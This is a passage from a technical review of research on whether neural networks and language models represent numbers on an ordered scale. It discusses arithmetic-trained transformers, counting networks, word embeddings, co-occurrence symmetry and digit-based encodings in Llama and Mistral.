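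The rows for another digit and another operator are controls. Each vector comes from a whole problem, and the numbers in a problem are related because x₁ + x₂ must be divisible by x₃ for the answer to be a whole number. If the distances only reflected how similar two problems were overall, distances between vectors at x₁ would correlate with differences in x₃ about as strongly as with differences in x₁. They correlate only weakly with differences in x₃, so they mostly reflect the number at their own position. The control is less decisive for operators. In the standard transformer, the correlation with the wrong result is still about half as large as with the right one.

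Correlations for individual operators varied widely around the pooled figure of 0.31. The correlation was 0.66 for the second multiplication sign in form 2 in the TP-Transformer, but 0.13 for the multiplication sign in form 3. The correlations also changed across layers in a way that looks like calculation. In the TP-Transformer's first layer, vectors at a division sign seemed to follow the sum in the numerator, and in later layers they followed the result of the division.

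### How to read a correlation of 0.44

These correlations compare individual vectors, one per problem, rather than centroids, so averaging has not reduced the variation between problems. A correlation of 0.44 here may therefore reflect as good a scale as a much higher correlation between centroids.

A perfectly even number scale can still produce a low correlation between vector distance and numerical distance if the vectors also encode other properties. Suppose the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of k independent squared differences with equal variance, one of which is numerical. The correlation between the squared distance and the squared numerical difference is then 1/√k, or about 0.45 for five properties and 0.32 for ten. Rank correlations between ordinary distances behave similarly. The results of Russin and colleagues are therefore compatible with an excellent number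 scale in vectors that also encode a good deal of other information.

These results could also come from a network with no numerical scale. Such a network could give every 7 the same vector and place any two different digits equally far apart, so that it distinguishes the digits without ordering them. Pairs of equal digits would still have a numerical difference of zero and a vector distance of zero, which is enough to create a correlation. If the digits 1 to 9 are equally common and the comparison includes pairs of equal digits, the Spearman correlation is about 0.55, higher than the one in the table. The mismatched control doesn't rule out this explanation, because such a network would also score close to zero on the wrong digit.

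Russin and colleagues do not say whether they left out pairs of equal digits. Recomputing the correlation on unequal digits alone would show whether it depends on those pairs. The paper also has other evidence of order. In a t-SNE plot of the TP-Transformer's first layer, the digits are partly arranged in their natural sequence, which would be unlikely if the network had encoded only their identity.

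The operator results have a different weakness, which also affects centroids of sums. The numbers being added tend to rise with the result. With independent random digits, if the vector at a plus sign contained the two digits on separate, evenly spaced axes, but not their sum, the distances between vectors would still have a correlation of about 0.6 with the differences between sums. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may contain the original digits as well as the sum. A useful control would be to test whether the vectors follow the difference x₁ − x₂ as well as they follow x₁ + x₂. They would if they held only the two digits, but would follow the sum better if they held the sum.

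The change at the division sign is harder to explain by stored digits alone, because a fixed copy would not track first the sum and then the quotient. The operator results therefore make it plausible that the networks compute intermediate values, but they are weaker evidence that these values lie on a scale.

### Recurrent networks that keep a count

Counting is a more direct test, because researchers can change a network's count and observe what it does next. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on sequences that begin with 1 to 20 object tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network then has to produce as many response tokens as there were objects, and stop. The training signal is ordinary next-token prediction. No token stands for a quantity, and the loss has no term for how far off a count is.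 They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and used them to test generalisation.

Some of the networks were recurrent, so they read one token at a time and carried all their information forward in a single state vector. When the object and response tokens were different, a plot of the state's two main directions of variation matched the counting argument's prediction. The state moved along a line as objects arrived, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line as the network produced its responses.

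To test whether the network used this count, the researchers trained a rotation of the network's state that gathers the count into a few dimensions. They then copied the values in those dimensions from one sequence into another. If the network uses the count, replacing a count of 3 with a count of 8 should make it produce eight more responses. In these recurrent networks, such transfers usually had the predicted effect.

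Transfers failed more often when the counts were large and when the old and new counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count "graded". If the network had stored each quantity as a separate symbol, there would be no obvious reason for replacing a 3 with a 4 to work better than replacing it with a 17. The pattern resembles the size and distance effects in people, but it is indirect evidence of distance because it comes from the success of an intervention, not from measured distances between counts. Part of the pattern may also come from extra training on small counts, which are more common in the data because a network has to pass through 1, 2 and 3 on the way to 20. Small counts were also more common in the examples used to learn the rotation.

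The network in this experiment could have learned order from the training sequence, where each count leads to the next, from 4 objects to 5 and then to 6, even though no label gave the order. It still had to find a way to represent that succession, and nothing in the task specified that the representation should be a line.

When the researchers changed the task slightly so that the same token stood for both objects and responses, the state returned to the start of a parallel line and moved forward again, instead of moving back along the original line. Its rate of movement depended on how many objects there had been. The researchers could still transfer a count reliably, but only with a more flexible mapping that allows the directions for different variables to overlap.

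*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compared recurrent networks trained to match the number of objects, give its remainder after division by 4, or round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network had a numerical variable that could be transferred between sequences, but transfers between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. This supports the idea that tasks shape how networks represent number, but it also means there may be no single scale that every counting task produces.

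### The counting robot

Shangguan and colleagues trained a robot's neural network on two tasks. At the end of each sequence, the network chose one of ten labels for the count, with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. At every step, it also predicted the positions of two joints in the robot's arm. The distances between the network's centroids correlated with numerical difference at 0.66 to 0.76.

The joint positions are continuous, and the arm moves as it visits the objects, so they might have given the network a scale. The researchers tested this by shuffling the joint positions between examples, which made the motor task unrelated to the pictures. The correlations hardly changed. In the second recurrent layer, for instance, they were 0.72 with the correct positions and 0.73 with shuffled ones when the network trained on a tenth of the data. The numerical arrangement therefore doesn't come from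 the match between arm and image.

The length of the sequence is a more serious possibility. The arm visits the objects one after another, so a count of 8 takes more steps than a count of 3, and the network may represent only how many steps have passed. Even a recurrent rule that has learned nothing can produce such an order. For example, if a state starts at 0 and each step multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 1, it passes through 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95. These values are in order, and the gaps between them shrink, as they do in the robot's network. To separate number from elapsed time, researchers could include steps on which the arm moves but doesn't find a new object.

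The correlation also doesn't determine the shape of the scale, since even a perfectly logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 would score 0.85. In the same network, Shangguan and colleagues found a plane in which the final state turns by about 30.6 degrees for each additional object. From 1 to 10 it turns by 275 degrees, 85 degrees short of a full circle. If the states lay on a circle in this plane, 10 would be closer to 1 than 4 is, since 4 is 92 degrees from 1. The straight-line distances between these points would still correlate with numerical difference at about 0.88, because only a few pairs are more than halfway around the circle from each other, where the distance starts to shrink. A correlation of 0.76 between centroids is therefore good evidence that small steps in number usually mean small steps in the network, but it doesn't establish that this holds across the whole range.

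### A network that learned from putting and taking

Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network without count labels. The network received images of scattered squares before and after an action and learned to classify the action as "put", which adds a square, "take", which removes one, or "shake", which only moves the squares around. Training images contained at most three squares.

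The network converted each image into a vector, and a classifier compared the two vectors to identify the action. When the researchers gave it new images with up to 30 squares, the vectors fell along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. This happened with both two-dimensional and 256-dimensional vectors. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each number up to about six, but overlapped for larger numbers. Measured in units of the distance from 0 to 1, an image's position on the line gave its number of squares to within about 10 to 15 per cent.

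Much of this scale comes from the training signal. "Put" marks two images whose numbers differ by +1, "take" marks a difference of −1, and "shake" a difference of 0. A simple way to tell the actions apart is to place all images with the same number together and make each extra square a step in the same direction. Kondapaneni and Perona recognise that this resembles contrastive learning, in which a designer specifies which examples should be close together, but they reply that here the network has to learn for itself what the actions imply for distance.

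Their reply is fair about the labels, since none of them marks "put" as the opposite of "take". But the actions still add or remove one object at a time, so the order from 0 to 3 is not very surprising. The order from 4 to 30 is more impressive because the network never trained on such images. The network got steadily worse at naming actions beyond three squares, yet the line kept its order. This is good evidence that the network found a general property of the images, though that property need not be number.

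### Number, area and spacing in images

Perimeter and spread usually grow with the number of dots, so a network can place eight dots near nine just by preserving similarities in its input, which it can't do with written digits.

Kondapaneni and Perona dealt with part of this problem by varying the size and contrast of the squares. They then checked whether the network made more errors on difficult comparisons, such as 16 squares against 18, when brightness, total area or the area covered by the group was misleading. They found no large bias, but they note that there is still no principled analysis of what such images reveal about number.

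In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) studied ResNet-50, a network trained to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. This task has nothing to do with quantity, and the training loss treats all wrong categories alike. They showed the network images of one to nine items and measured the cosine similarity of the vectors it produced. Similarity fell as the numerical difference grew, and this distance effect strengthened during training.

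The simplest images held the total area of the dots constant, and another set held the total circumference constant. Both sets leave other cues to number. From one dot to nine, the total circumference triples in the first set, and the total area shrinks to a ninth in the second. The individual dots also get smaller in both sets as their number rises, so a network could produce the distance effect by representing dot size. The effect survived in a harder set that also varied shape and total area at random, which weakens that explanation. The distance effect was weak for clip art and other pictures found online. The paper is inconsistent about the equal-area images, listing them once as an exception to the distance effect and elsewhere among the sets with the strongest results.

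Testolin and colleagues first trained networks to reproduce unlabelled images of dots, then trained a simple classifier to pick which of two images had more dots. After one pass through the images, the classifier's choices followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than their number. After 200 passes, they followed number more closely than any other property, and the smallest difference in number that the networks could reliably detect had shrunk by about a third.

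Over the same period, the correlation between the networks' internal distances and numerical difference fell. Number became easier to read from the vectors but accounted for less of their overall arrangement. The researchers suggest that training separated number from the other properties. If so, the early correlation was high partly because number, perimeter and spread were mixed together, and a network can get better at number while its distances correlate less with numerical difference.

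### Does success at the task force an order?

A network that adds numbers by adding vectors must space them evenly, but a network can get correct answers without adding vectors. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which add like hours on a ten-hour clock, where 7 + 5 gives 2. Suppose a network places each digit n at hour 3n, so that 1 is at 3, 2 is at 6, 3 is at 9 and 4 is at 2. Adding the positions still gives the right answer every time. The sum 1 + 2 becomes 3 + 6, which is 9, the position of 3. But 1 is next to 4 and three hours away from 2.

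The results of Russin and colleagues also show that higher accuracy need not come with a stronger encoding of numerical distance. The standard transformer solved 98.5 per cent of the problems in form 4, yet the correlations at its operators were only 0.17 to 0.30. In form 3 it solved 38 per cent, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.38. The network may represent the numerical results elsewhere or in another way, but a clear scale at the operators is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

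For some tasks, order isn't useful. Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, trained small networks to give the number that follows each number from 0 to 98. One version had a separate input unit and output unit for every number. In all 25 runs, it learned the training pairs perfectly but got every held-out number wrong, and its internal vectors showed no systematic numerical pattern.

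The network fails because each number appears as an answer in only one pair. If 41 → 42 is missing from training, nothing trains the network to produce 42. The task would be just as easy if the numbers were randomly relabeled. Addition problems, by contrast, pair each number with many others, and sums such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 have to agree. The argument that networks learn distance relies on this agreement between many problems, which learning a list of successors does not require.

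A second version received the tens digit and the ones digit on separate units. It correctly answered 93 per cent of the training pairs and 24 per cent of the held-out pairs. The average cosine similarity between the representations of a number and its successor was 0.74 when both had the same tens digit and 0.65 when the tens digit changed, as from 29 to 30. The representations showed some order, but it followed the written form of the numbers, which the researchers had built into the input.

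Even exact counting does not require a running count. Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on their matching task. These networks can look back at all the earlier tokens, and they recomputed at every step whether the responses matched the objects. Replacing the latest hidden state with one from another sequence did not transfer a count, although it would have in a recurrent network. The pressure to form a number line is therefore strongest in networks that must carry a quantity forward in a limited space.

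### What untrained networks have

Training on sums or counts cannot explain why a network places similar quantities close together if the network already does so with random weights. Kondapaneni and Perona, as well as Shangguan and colleagues, cite a 2021 experiment in which Gwangsu Kim and others found units that respond to particular quantities in untrained image networks. Pictures of similar quantities are already similar, and random weights can preserve some of that similarity, which may explain the result.

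Wang and Varma found no distance effect at the first checkpoints they plotted and a clear one later, which seems to conflict with Kim's results. But their first checkpoint comes after a full pass through 1.28 million photographs, so it doesn't show what the network did with random weights. The two experiments also measured different things. Kim's examined individual units, and among thousands of random units some may well respond most to four dots. Wang and Varma compared whole vectors, and a few such units would have little effect on those. A network could have number-sensitive units from the start and learn to arrange its vectors by number only through training.

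Part of the dispute comes from the word "untrained". Kondapaneni and Perona's network was not trained on number labels, but its first three layers came from a network that had learned to recognise photographs. ResNet-50 was not trained on quantity either, but its training images included many with one, two or several similar objects. Only a network with random weights can show how much of the arrangement comes from the images and the network's design.

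Russin and colleagues did not test an untrained version of their transformers, although that comparison would be especially useful. Before training, a transformer gives each digit character a random vector, so 7 is no closer to 8 than to 2, except by chance. But two 7s in the same position start with the same vector, which could produce a positive correlation if the test includes pairs of equal digits. Among unequal digits, the correlation should be close to zero, apart from chance differences between the ten vectors. If training then produced a clear correlation among unequal digits, the network would have learned it.

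## The case that numerical order comes from how number words are used

Since a language model's vectors start out random, any order among the numbers has to come from the training text. Much of that text contains no sums, but it still carries information about numbers. In "The family has three children", "two" or "four" would fit almost as well as "three", while "thirty" would be very odd. On this view, any model that places words according to their contexts will put neighbouring numbers close together, without doing any arithmetic. The view relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

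### From counts to vectors

The simplest way to turn contexts into vectors is to count words. Landauer and Dumais (1997) did this in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* with a method called latent semantic analysis (LSA). They took roughly the first 150 words of each of 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students and counted how often each word occurred in each excerpt. They put the counts in a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each article.

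They then replaced each count with ln(1 + count) divided by the word's entropy, which measures how evenly the word is spread over the articles. A word that occurs once in each of 1,000 articles has an entropy of 6.9, and one that occurs once in each of two articles has an entropy of 0.69. Each occurrence of the rarer word gets ten times the weight because it reveals more about the article's topic.

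Comparing the rows of this table directly works badly because words with similar meanings may never occur in the same article. "Overweight" and "corpulent" mean nearly the same, for example, but a writer normally picks one of them. Landauer and Dumais therefore used singular value decomposition, which replaces the 30,473 columns with about 300 that reproduce the original table as closely as possible. The smaller table cannot record every article separately, so words that occur with the same other words end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

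On a multiple-choice synonym test, LSA scored 16 per cent with the full table and 52.5 per cent with about 300 columns, after a correction for guessing. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 52.7 per cent.

LSA ignores spelling and word order. If an article contained "7 + 5 = 12", the table would record only that 7, 5 and 12 occurred in the same article, so LSA cannot learn what the sum means.

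### The digits in an encyclopedia

Moyer and Landauer timed people comparing digits in 1967, and thirty years later Landauer and Dumais checked how LSA had arranged the same digits. They calculated the cosine distance for all 36 pairs of the digits 1 to 9, then used multidimensional scaling, which looks for positions that reproduce those distances. Three dimensions accounted for almost all of the differences between the digits, and the digits were in numerical order along the strongest dimension. The chance that a random arrangement of nine digits would be in order, in either direction, is 1 in 181,440.

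The digits' positions on this dimension correlated with the logarithm of their values at 0.98. Landauer and Dumais suggest that people treat digits as if they lay on a logarithmic scale because the digits' use in text implies one. However, evenly spaced positions from 1 to 9 would correlate with the logarithm at 0.95, so the result is much better evidence of order than of spacing. Landauer and Dumais also point out that small digits are more frequent in English, so the dimension may partly reflect frequency.

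### Number words in nine languages

Newer methods train a small network to predict words from the words around them. The network starts with random vectors and adjusts them after each prediction, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, used such vectors trained on 2.8 billion words of English. They examined "two" to "twenty" and left out "one" because it is often a pronoun.

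Across the 171 pairs, cosine distance correlated with numerical difference at 0.76. This could have come from phrases such as "two or three times a week", in which neighbouring numbers occur side by side, so Rinaldi and Marelli counted how often each pair occurred in the same sentence. These counts correlated only weakly with numerical difference (−0.26), and controlling for them reduced the 0.76 correlation only to 0.74. Neighbouring numbers have similar vectors mainly because they occur in similar sentences, not because they occur in the same sentence.

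The "Weber's law" in the title is the general rule behind the ratio effect. To test it, Rinaldi and Marelli predicted the ratio of two numbers from the cosine distance between their vectors and the variance of each vector's entries. These three measures together explained 80 per cent of the variation in the ratios.

This figure is less striking than it seems, because the variance of a vector's entries describes one word, not the distance between two. The variance rises with the number (a correlation of 0.82), so the variances for two words roughly indicate both numbers and therefore their ratio. Word frequency does the same, and the frequencies of the two words explained 77 per cent of the variation by themselves. Adding cosine distance raised this to 83 per cent, and the increase is a little over a quarter of what frequency had left unexplained. The distances therefore contain some information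 about ratio that frequency doesn't, but frequency alone accounts for most of the headline result.

Rinaldi and Marelli found the same pattern in Dutch, German, Italian, French, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Esperanto. They attribute it to the approximate number system, an evolutionarily old ability to estimate quantities, which they think influences people's choice of number words. A simpler explanation is that the things people write about come in typical quantities. Families usually have two or three children and school classes have twenty or thirty, so 2 and 3 share contexts, as do 20 and 30. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using only vectors computed from text. Rinaldi and Marelli acknowledge that they have no causal account of how a sense of quantity would affect language.

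For comparison, they numbered the months from 1 to 12 and repeated the analysis. This explained only 25 per cent of the variation, which they take as evidence that number words are special. But this numbering puts December as far as possible from January, although the two are adjacent in the calendar and, as later work shows, in the vectors. The low figure shows that months don't follow a ratio scale, but their vectors could still be ordered.

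### Reading values out of standard embeddings

If word use gives numbers an order, a number's value should be readable from its embedding. Wallace, Wang and colleagues tested this on several widely used embeddings in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019). They trained probes on a random 80 per cent of the whole numbers in a range and tested them on the other 20 per cent. The probes had to estimate a number's value, add two numbers, or find the largest of five.

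GloVe, which learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, was among the strongest methods and did far better than random vectors. It can't see the digits inside a numeral, so its information about value must come from the contexts in which the numeral appears. A linear probe did about as well as a more complicated one on the numbers from 0 to 99, but it did worse on the numbers from 0 to 999. Networks that read numerals character by character did better than GloVe even before any training, which suggests that spelling also carries a lot of information about value.

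The probes failed on numbers outside the range they were trained on. Those trained on numbers between −500 and 500 were accurate for other numbers in that range, but not for larger numbers up to 2,000. A question-answering system that used GloVe together with a character-based network had a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues changed the numbers in its reading passages and asked questions such as which field goal was the longest. The system's score fell from 67.7 to 64.1 out of 100 when they added between 1 and 20 to every number, and to 40.4 when they added between 21 and 100.

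The usage account is harder to apply to large numbers. Writers use 3 constantly but hardly ever use 48,173, so a method that learns only from the contexts of whole words has almost no data on the larger number. At best, word use can explain a scale for common numbers. To extend that scale to rare numbers, a network has to use their digits.

Similar patterns appear in the embeddings of language models. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) reports the distance, size and ratio effects in the similarities between embeddings of number words and of digits, in models with different architectures. The number words are more useful evidence because "seven" and "eight" share no digits that could make their vectors similar. But language models are also trained on text that contains sums, so the order could have come from either prose or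 arithmetic.

### Why co-occurrence produces an order

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this kind of geometry mathematically. They start from P_ij, the probability that words i and j occur near each other. If the words were independent, this would equal P_i · P_j, the product of their separate probabilities. The excess over chance is

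M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is close to log[P_ij / (P_i P_j)] when the excess is small. It is 0 for two words that meet as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for two that meet twice as often.

Methods such as word2vec, which predicts words from their neighbours, learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this table. If the vectors have enough entries and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for i and j equals M_ij exactly.

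Now suppose that the excess for two numbers depends only on their difference, so that M_ij = C(|i − j|) for some function C. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both numbers up by the same amount changes nothing. The squared distance between the vectors is then

‖w_i − w_j‖² = 2C(0) − 2C(|i − j|).

If C falls as the difference between two numbers grows, the distance between their vectors rises. The vectors therefore satisfy the nearness claim, although the derivation doesn't involve adding or counting.

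The distances don't rise in proportion to the numerical difference, though. If C(d) = e^(−d/5), the excess falls to 37 per cent of its starting value over five steps, and two numbers that differ by 8 are only 2.1 times as far apart as two consecutive numbers. The rank correlation between vector distance and numerical difference would still be perfect, apart from ties, even though the numbers lie on a sharply bending curve.

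The shape of this curve comes from the eigenvectors of the table, which are patterns that keep their shape when multiplied by it. Take a wave that has the value cos(kj) at each number j. Away from the ends of the range, multiplying it by the table gives, at number i, the sum of C(|d|) · cos(k(i + d)) over all differences d. Expanding the cosine gives

cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) cos(kd) − sin(ki) sin(kd).

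The sine terms for d and −d cancel, which leaves

cos(ki) · Σ C(|d|) cos(kd).

This is the original wave multiplied by a constant, λ, so the wave is an eigenvector. Each wave supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, with a size proportional to the square root of its λ. If C declines smoothly, slow waves have the largest λ, because cos(kd) stays close to 1 over the small differences where C is large. The word vectors therefore vary most along the coordinates supplied by the slowest waves.

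For a cycle such as the months, each slow wave comes as a sine and a cosine of equal size, which together trace a circle. For a line with two ends, the slowest wave left after subtracting the average vector rises from one end to the other, which puts the numbers in order. The next wave is U-shaped and bends the line into an arch, and faster waves add ripples.

The rising wave puts the numbers in perfect order only if C falls slowly enough. With an exponential C and the numbers 1 to 9, the excess must take more than about 4.5 steps to fall to 37 per cent. If it falls faster, the wave turns back near its ends, and 9 lands below 8. With five steps, the order is still correct, but only barely. The numbers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 lie at 0, 0.43, 0.77, 0.97 and 0.98 on the wave, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 lie at the matching negative values. In a plot of this direction alone, 8 and 9 would almost coincide, although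 their full vectors are exactly as far apart as those for 5 and 6.

This kind of curvature may contribute to the failures Wallace and colleagues found. A linear probe fitted to this wave at 4, 5 and 6 would give 7.3 for 9. A probe can use faster waves to correct such errors within its training range, but the correction may not hold outside it. The geometry can't be the whole explanation, because networks that learned their own number vectors together with the probe also failed on larger numbers.

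The derivation predicts a bent number line, which fits the encyclopedia result, where Landauer and Dumais needed three dimensions to account for almost all the differences between digits. A straight line would need only one. The derivation does not explain why the scale was logarithmic, because translation symmetry squeezes the rising wave equally at both ends, while a logarithmic scale is squeezed only at the upper end. A logarithmic scale would follow if co-occurrence depended on the ratio of two numbers instead of their difference, since the same derivation would then apply to their logarithms.

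### Months, years and an altered corpus

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, historical years and American states. They computed embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and took hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The months formed a circle in both, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve of the predicted shape.

Years are the closest test of a number line because they are numerals in sequence. But they name dates, and writers mention neighbouring years together because events last for several years or follow one another. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states because the model receives each digit as a separate token. The theory has therefore passed a test on numerals that name dates, but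 not on numerals that stand for quantities.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from differences to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. It applies the theory to musical chords, where the symmetries of transposition and inversion account for the circle of fifths that appears in learned chord embeddings. Chords don't stand for quantities, so a regular geometry can arise even when no item is larger than another.

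Karkada and colleagues also set the excess co-occurrence between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 entries per vector. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, because the use of thousands of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so it helps to place both months even without information about how often they occur together. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore hardly affects the overall pattern.

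In a smaller version, the circle still appeared when the researchers combined the 12 months with only ten highly seasonal words, but not when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead. Evidently, only words that vary along the same scale can restore an order.

Words for things that come in typical quantities could do for numbers what "ski" and "beach" do for months. "Siblings" would occur more often with small numbers, and "passengers" with larger ones. Rinaldi and Marelli's result is consistent with this, since the correlation between vector distance and numerical difference hardly changed when they controlled for how often two number words occurred together. But they made this statistical adjustment after training. A stronger test would remove the co-occurrences of number words before training, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months.

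### Whether similar use amounts to knowledge of quantity

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they concern quantity. The months are arranged as regularly as the numbers, but December isn't a larger quantity than January. An order shows which items are neighbours, but quantity also requires one end to be larger than the other.

Co-occurrence among the numbers themselves can't determine which end of the scale is larger. Replacing every number from 1 to 9 with 10 minus itself preserves the size of every difference, so the table M stays the same. A network with only this table could place 8 between 7 and 9, but couldn't determine whether 9 is more or less than 7.

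Cacioli gives an example of a model that orders numbers but cannot compare them. Llama-3 and Mistral arrange numbers in much the same logarithmic way. When asked which of two quantities was larger, Llama was right 75.2 per cent of the time when they were almost equal (a ratio of 1.05) and 89.2 per cent of the time when one was three times the other. Mistral scored exactly 50 per cent on plain questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because its answers depended only on the order of the options. Cacioli concludes that Mistral's later training never gave it a way to use its scale for comparison.

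Landauer and Dumais anticipate the objection that such vectors are a "statistical mirage". They reply that people learn most words without directly experiencing what they refer to, and that knowing how words relate to one another reduces how much direct experience is needed. If someone already knows from text that "rabbit" is close to "animal" and "furry", a few sightings of a rabbit are enough to connect the word to the thing. The same argument works for numbers. Once the numbers are in order, a learner who finds out that 9 is more than 1 can tell which end of the scale is larger, and so which number is larger in pairs they have never compared.

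Text also contains information that isn't in the table of number pairs. People usually write "three" because there were three of something, so the contexts of number words reflect the sizes of real collections. Words such as "only", "crowd" and "dozens" could then indicate which end of the scale is larger. The probes of Wallace and colleagues estimated the values of numbers they hadn't been trained on, which supports this reply. GloVe's vectors must therefore contain information about value that is consistent from one number to the next.

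The objection is right that similar use doesn't give a network the ability to compare or add. But the reply is right that use provides information about quantity, and a network with this information needs much less further training to compare numbers. Landauer and Dumais leave open how people get from such a scale to exact addition and subtraction.

### How to separate use from arithmetic

Models seem able to learn some numerical order from either ordinary prose or arithmetic alone. LSA, which ignores word order, ordered the digits from encyclopedia articles. Russin and colleagues trained transformers only on mathematics problems, and the digits in those models were partly in order too. A large language model learns from both kinds of text, so finding a number line in one doesn't show which kind of text produced it.

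Where the scale is distorted is a clue to its source. A scale learned from sums should not be distorted at 20, which adds like any other number. A scale learned from prose might be, because people use 20 as a round number, which should give the word unusual contexts. When Rinaldi and Marelli compared the variance of each vector with the size of the number, "twenty" was the only one of the 19 words that lay far from the trend. A single word at the end of the range is weak evidence, but the same check on 12, 50 and 100 would be easy to do.

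Altering the training text would be a more decisive test. Researchers could train one model on text without calculations and another on text with the numbers in prose shuffled. If numerical order comes mainly from how number words are used, the first model should still learn it and the second should learn little of it.

A more precise version would swap "3" and "8" in ordinary sentences but leave all calculations unchanged. The embedding of "3" should then lie between those of "7" and "9" if prose determines the order, or between those of "2" and "4" if arithmetic does. The calculations must stay unchanged because swapping the numerals everywhere would only rename them, and both accounts would predict the same result.

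## The case that models encode digits and spelling rather than value

A language model receives 52 as a piece of text, and in much of its training text digits serve only as labels, as in the phone number 911. The model's vectors may therefore record a numeral's digits and their order rather than its value. On this view, the vectors for 52 and 53 are close because both numerals begin with 5, and researchers who find that vectors follow numerical distance may only have found shared digits.

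### Distance in spelling

Researchers usually measure how much two numerals differ in spelling by their edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one numeral into the other. Turning 199 into 200 takes three replacements, although the values differ by only 1, while turning 100 into 900 takes one replacement for a difference of 800.

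| Pair | Numerical difference | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 1 |
| 52 and 49 | 3 | 2 |
| 52 and 62 | 10 | 1 |

Closeness in value is easy to confuse with similarity in digits because neighbouring numbers usually share digits. Between 10 and 99, 81 of the 89 steps from one number to the next leave the tens digit unchanged.

Edit distance alone tracks numerical difference poorly. It treats replacing a 5 with a 6 the same as replacing a 5 with a 9, so 52 is as far from 62 as from 92. Across all pairs of two-digit numerals from 00 to 99, edit distance has a correlation of only 0.27 with numerical difference. Shared digits can explain much higher correlations only if the vectors also put the digits in order, with 5 closer to 6 than to 9. The digit account then still includes a number line, but only for the ten digits.

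### Errors that follow the digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) begins with the mistakes that models make. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the sums had between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o, a larger model, was also mostly off by multiples of 10 when it made mistakes adding 15 or 20 numbers.

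Levy and Geva argue that if a model added values on a scale and then converted the result into a numeral, its errors would usually be small. If the right answer is 833, slight noise should produce 831 or 834 more often than 823 or 633. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so tokenization doesn't confine its errors to one digit.

They also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6 per cent of the pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent in the tens, and 8 per cent in the hundreds. On any scale of value, 121 and 921 should be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

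The addition errors are evidence against a model that relies on a value scale alone, but they are consistent with one that combines a scale with digits. If a model represented a total as a rough magnitude and an exact last digit, noise in the magnitude would turn 833 into 823 or 843. The errors would then be multiples of 10 even though the model has a scale of value. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may have several representations of the same number.

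The comparison errors are harder to reconcile with a scale, because even a rough representation of magnitude would separate 121 from 921. But they show only that Llama doesn't rely on magnitude when it can compare digits. Cacioli found that Llama-3 compared two quantities more accurately as the ratio between them grew, and in that test the quantities came in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama couldn't compare these digit by digit, so it may represent magnitude but use it mainly when digits don't suffice.

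### Probes that find digits but not values

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the hidden states. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and took the hidden state at the last token. For each digit place, they trained a probe to convert the hidden state into a point on a circle, with the digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on this circle. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers and tested on the other 200. Averaged over layers from the third upwards, they got every digit right for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. A similar probe for the whole value, with 2,000 positions on one circle, was right at most 1 per cent of the time.

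The comparison between the whole-value probe and the digit probes is uneven, because neighbouring values on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart and the whole-value probe has to be 200 times as precise. If it were typically wrong by 1 per cent of the circle, it would miss by 20 and almost never be exactly right, but it would still put the numbers in nearly the right order. Levy and Geva themselves cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which the predictions of linear probes correlated highly with value but were rarely exact. A number line requires only the correlation. A probe with a different shape might also do better, since Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, refer to earlier findings that models' embeddings of numbers are often accurate but combine several waves.

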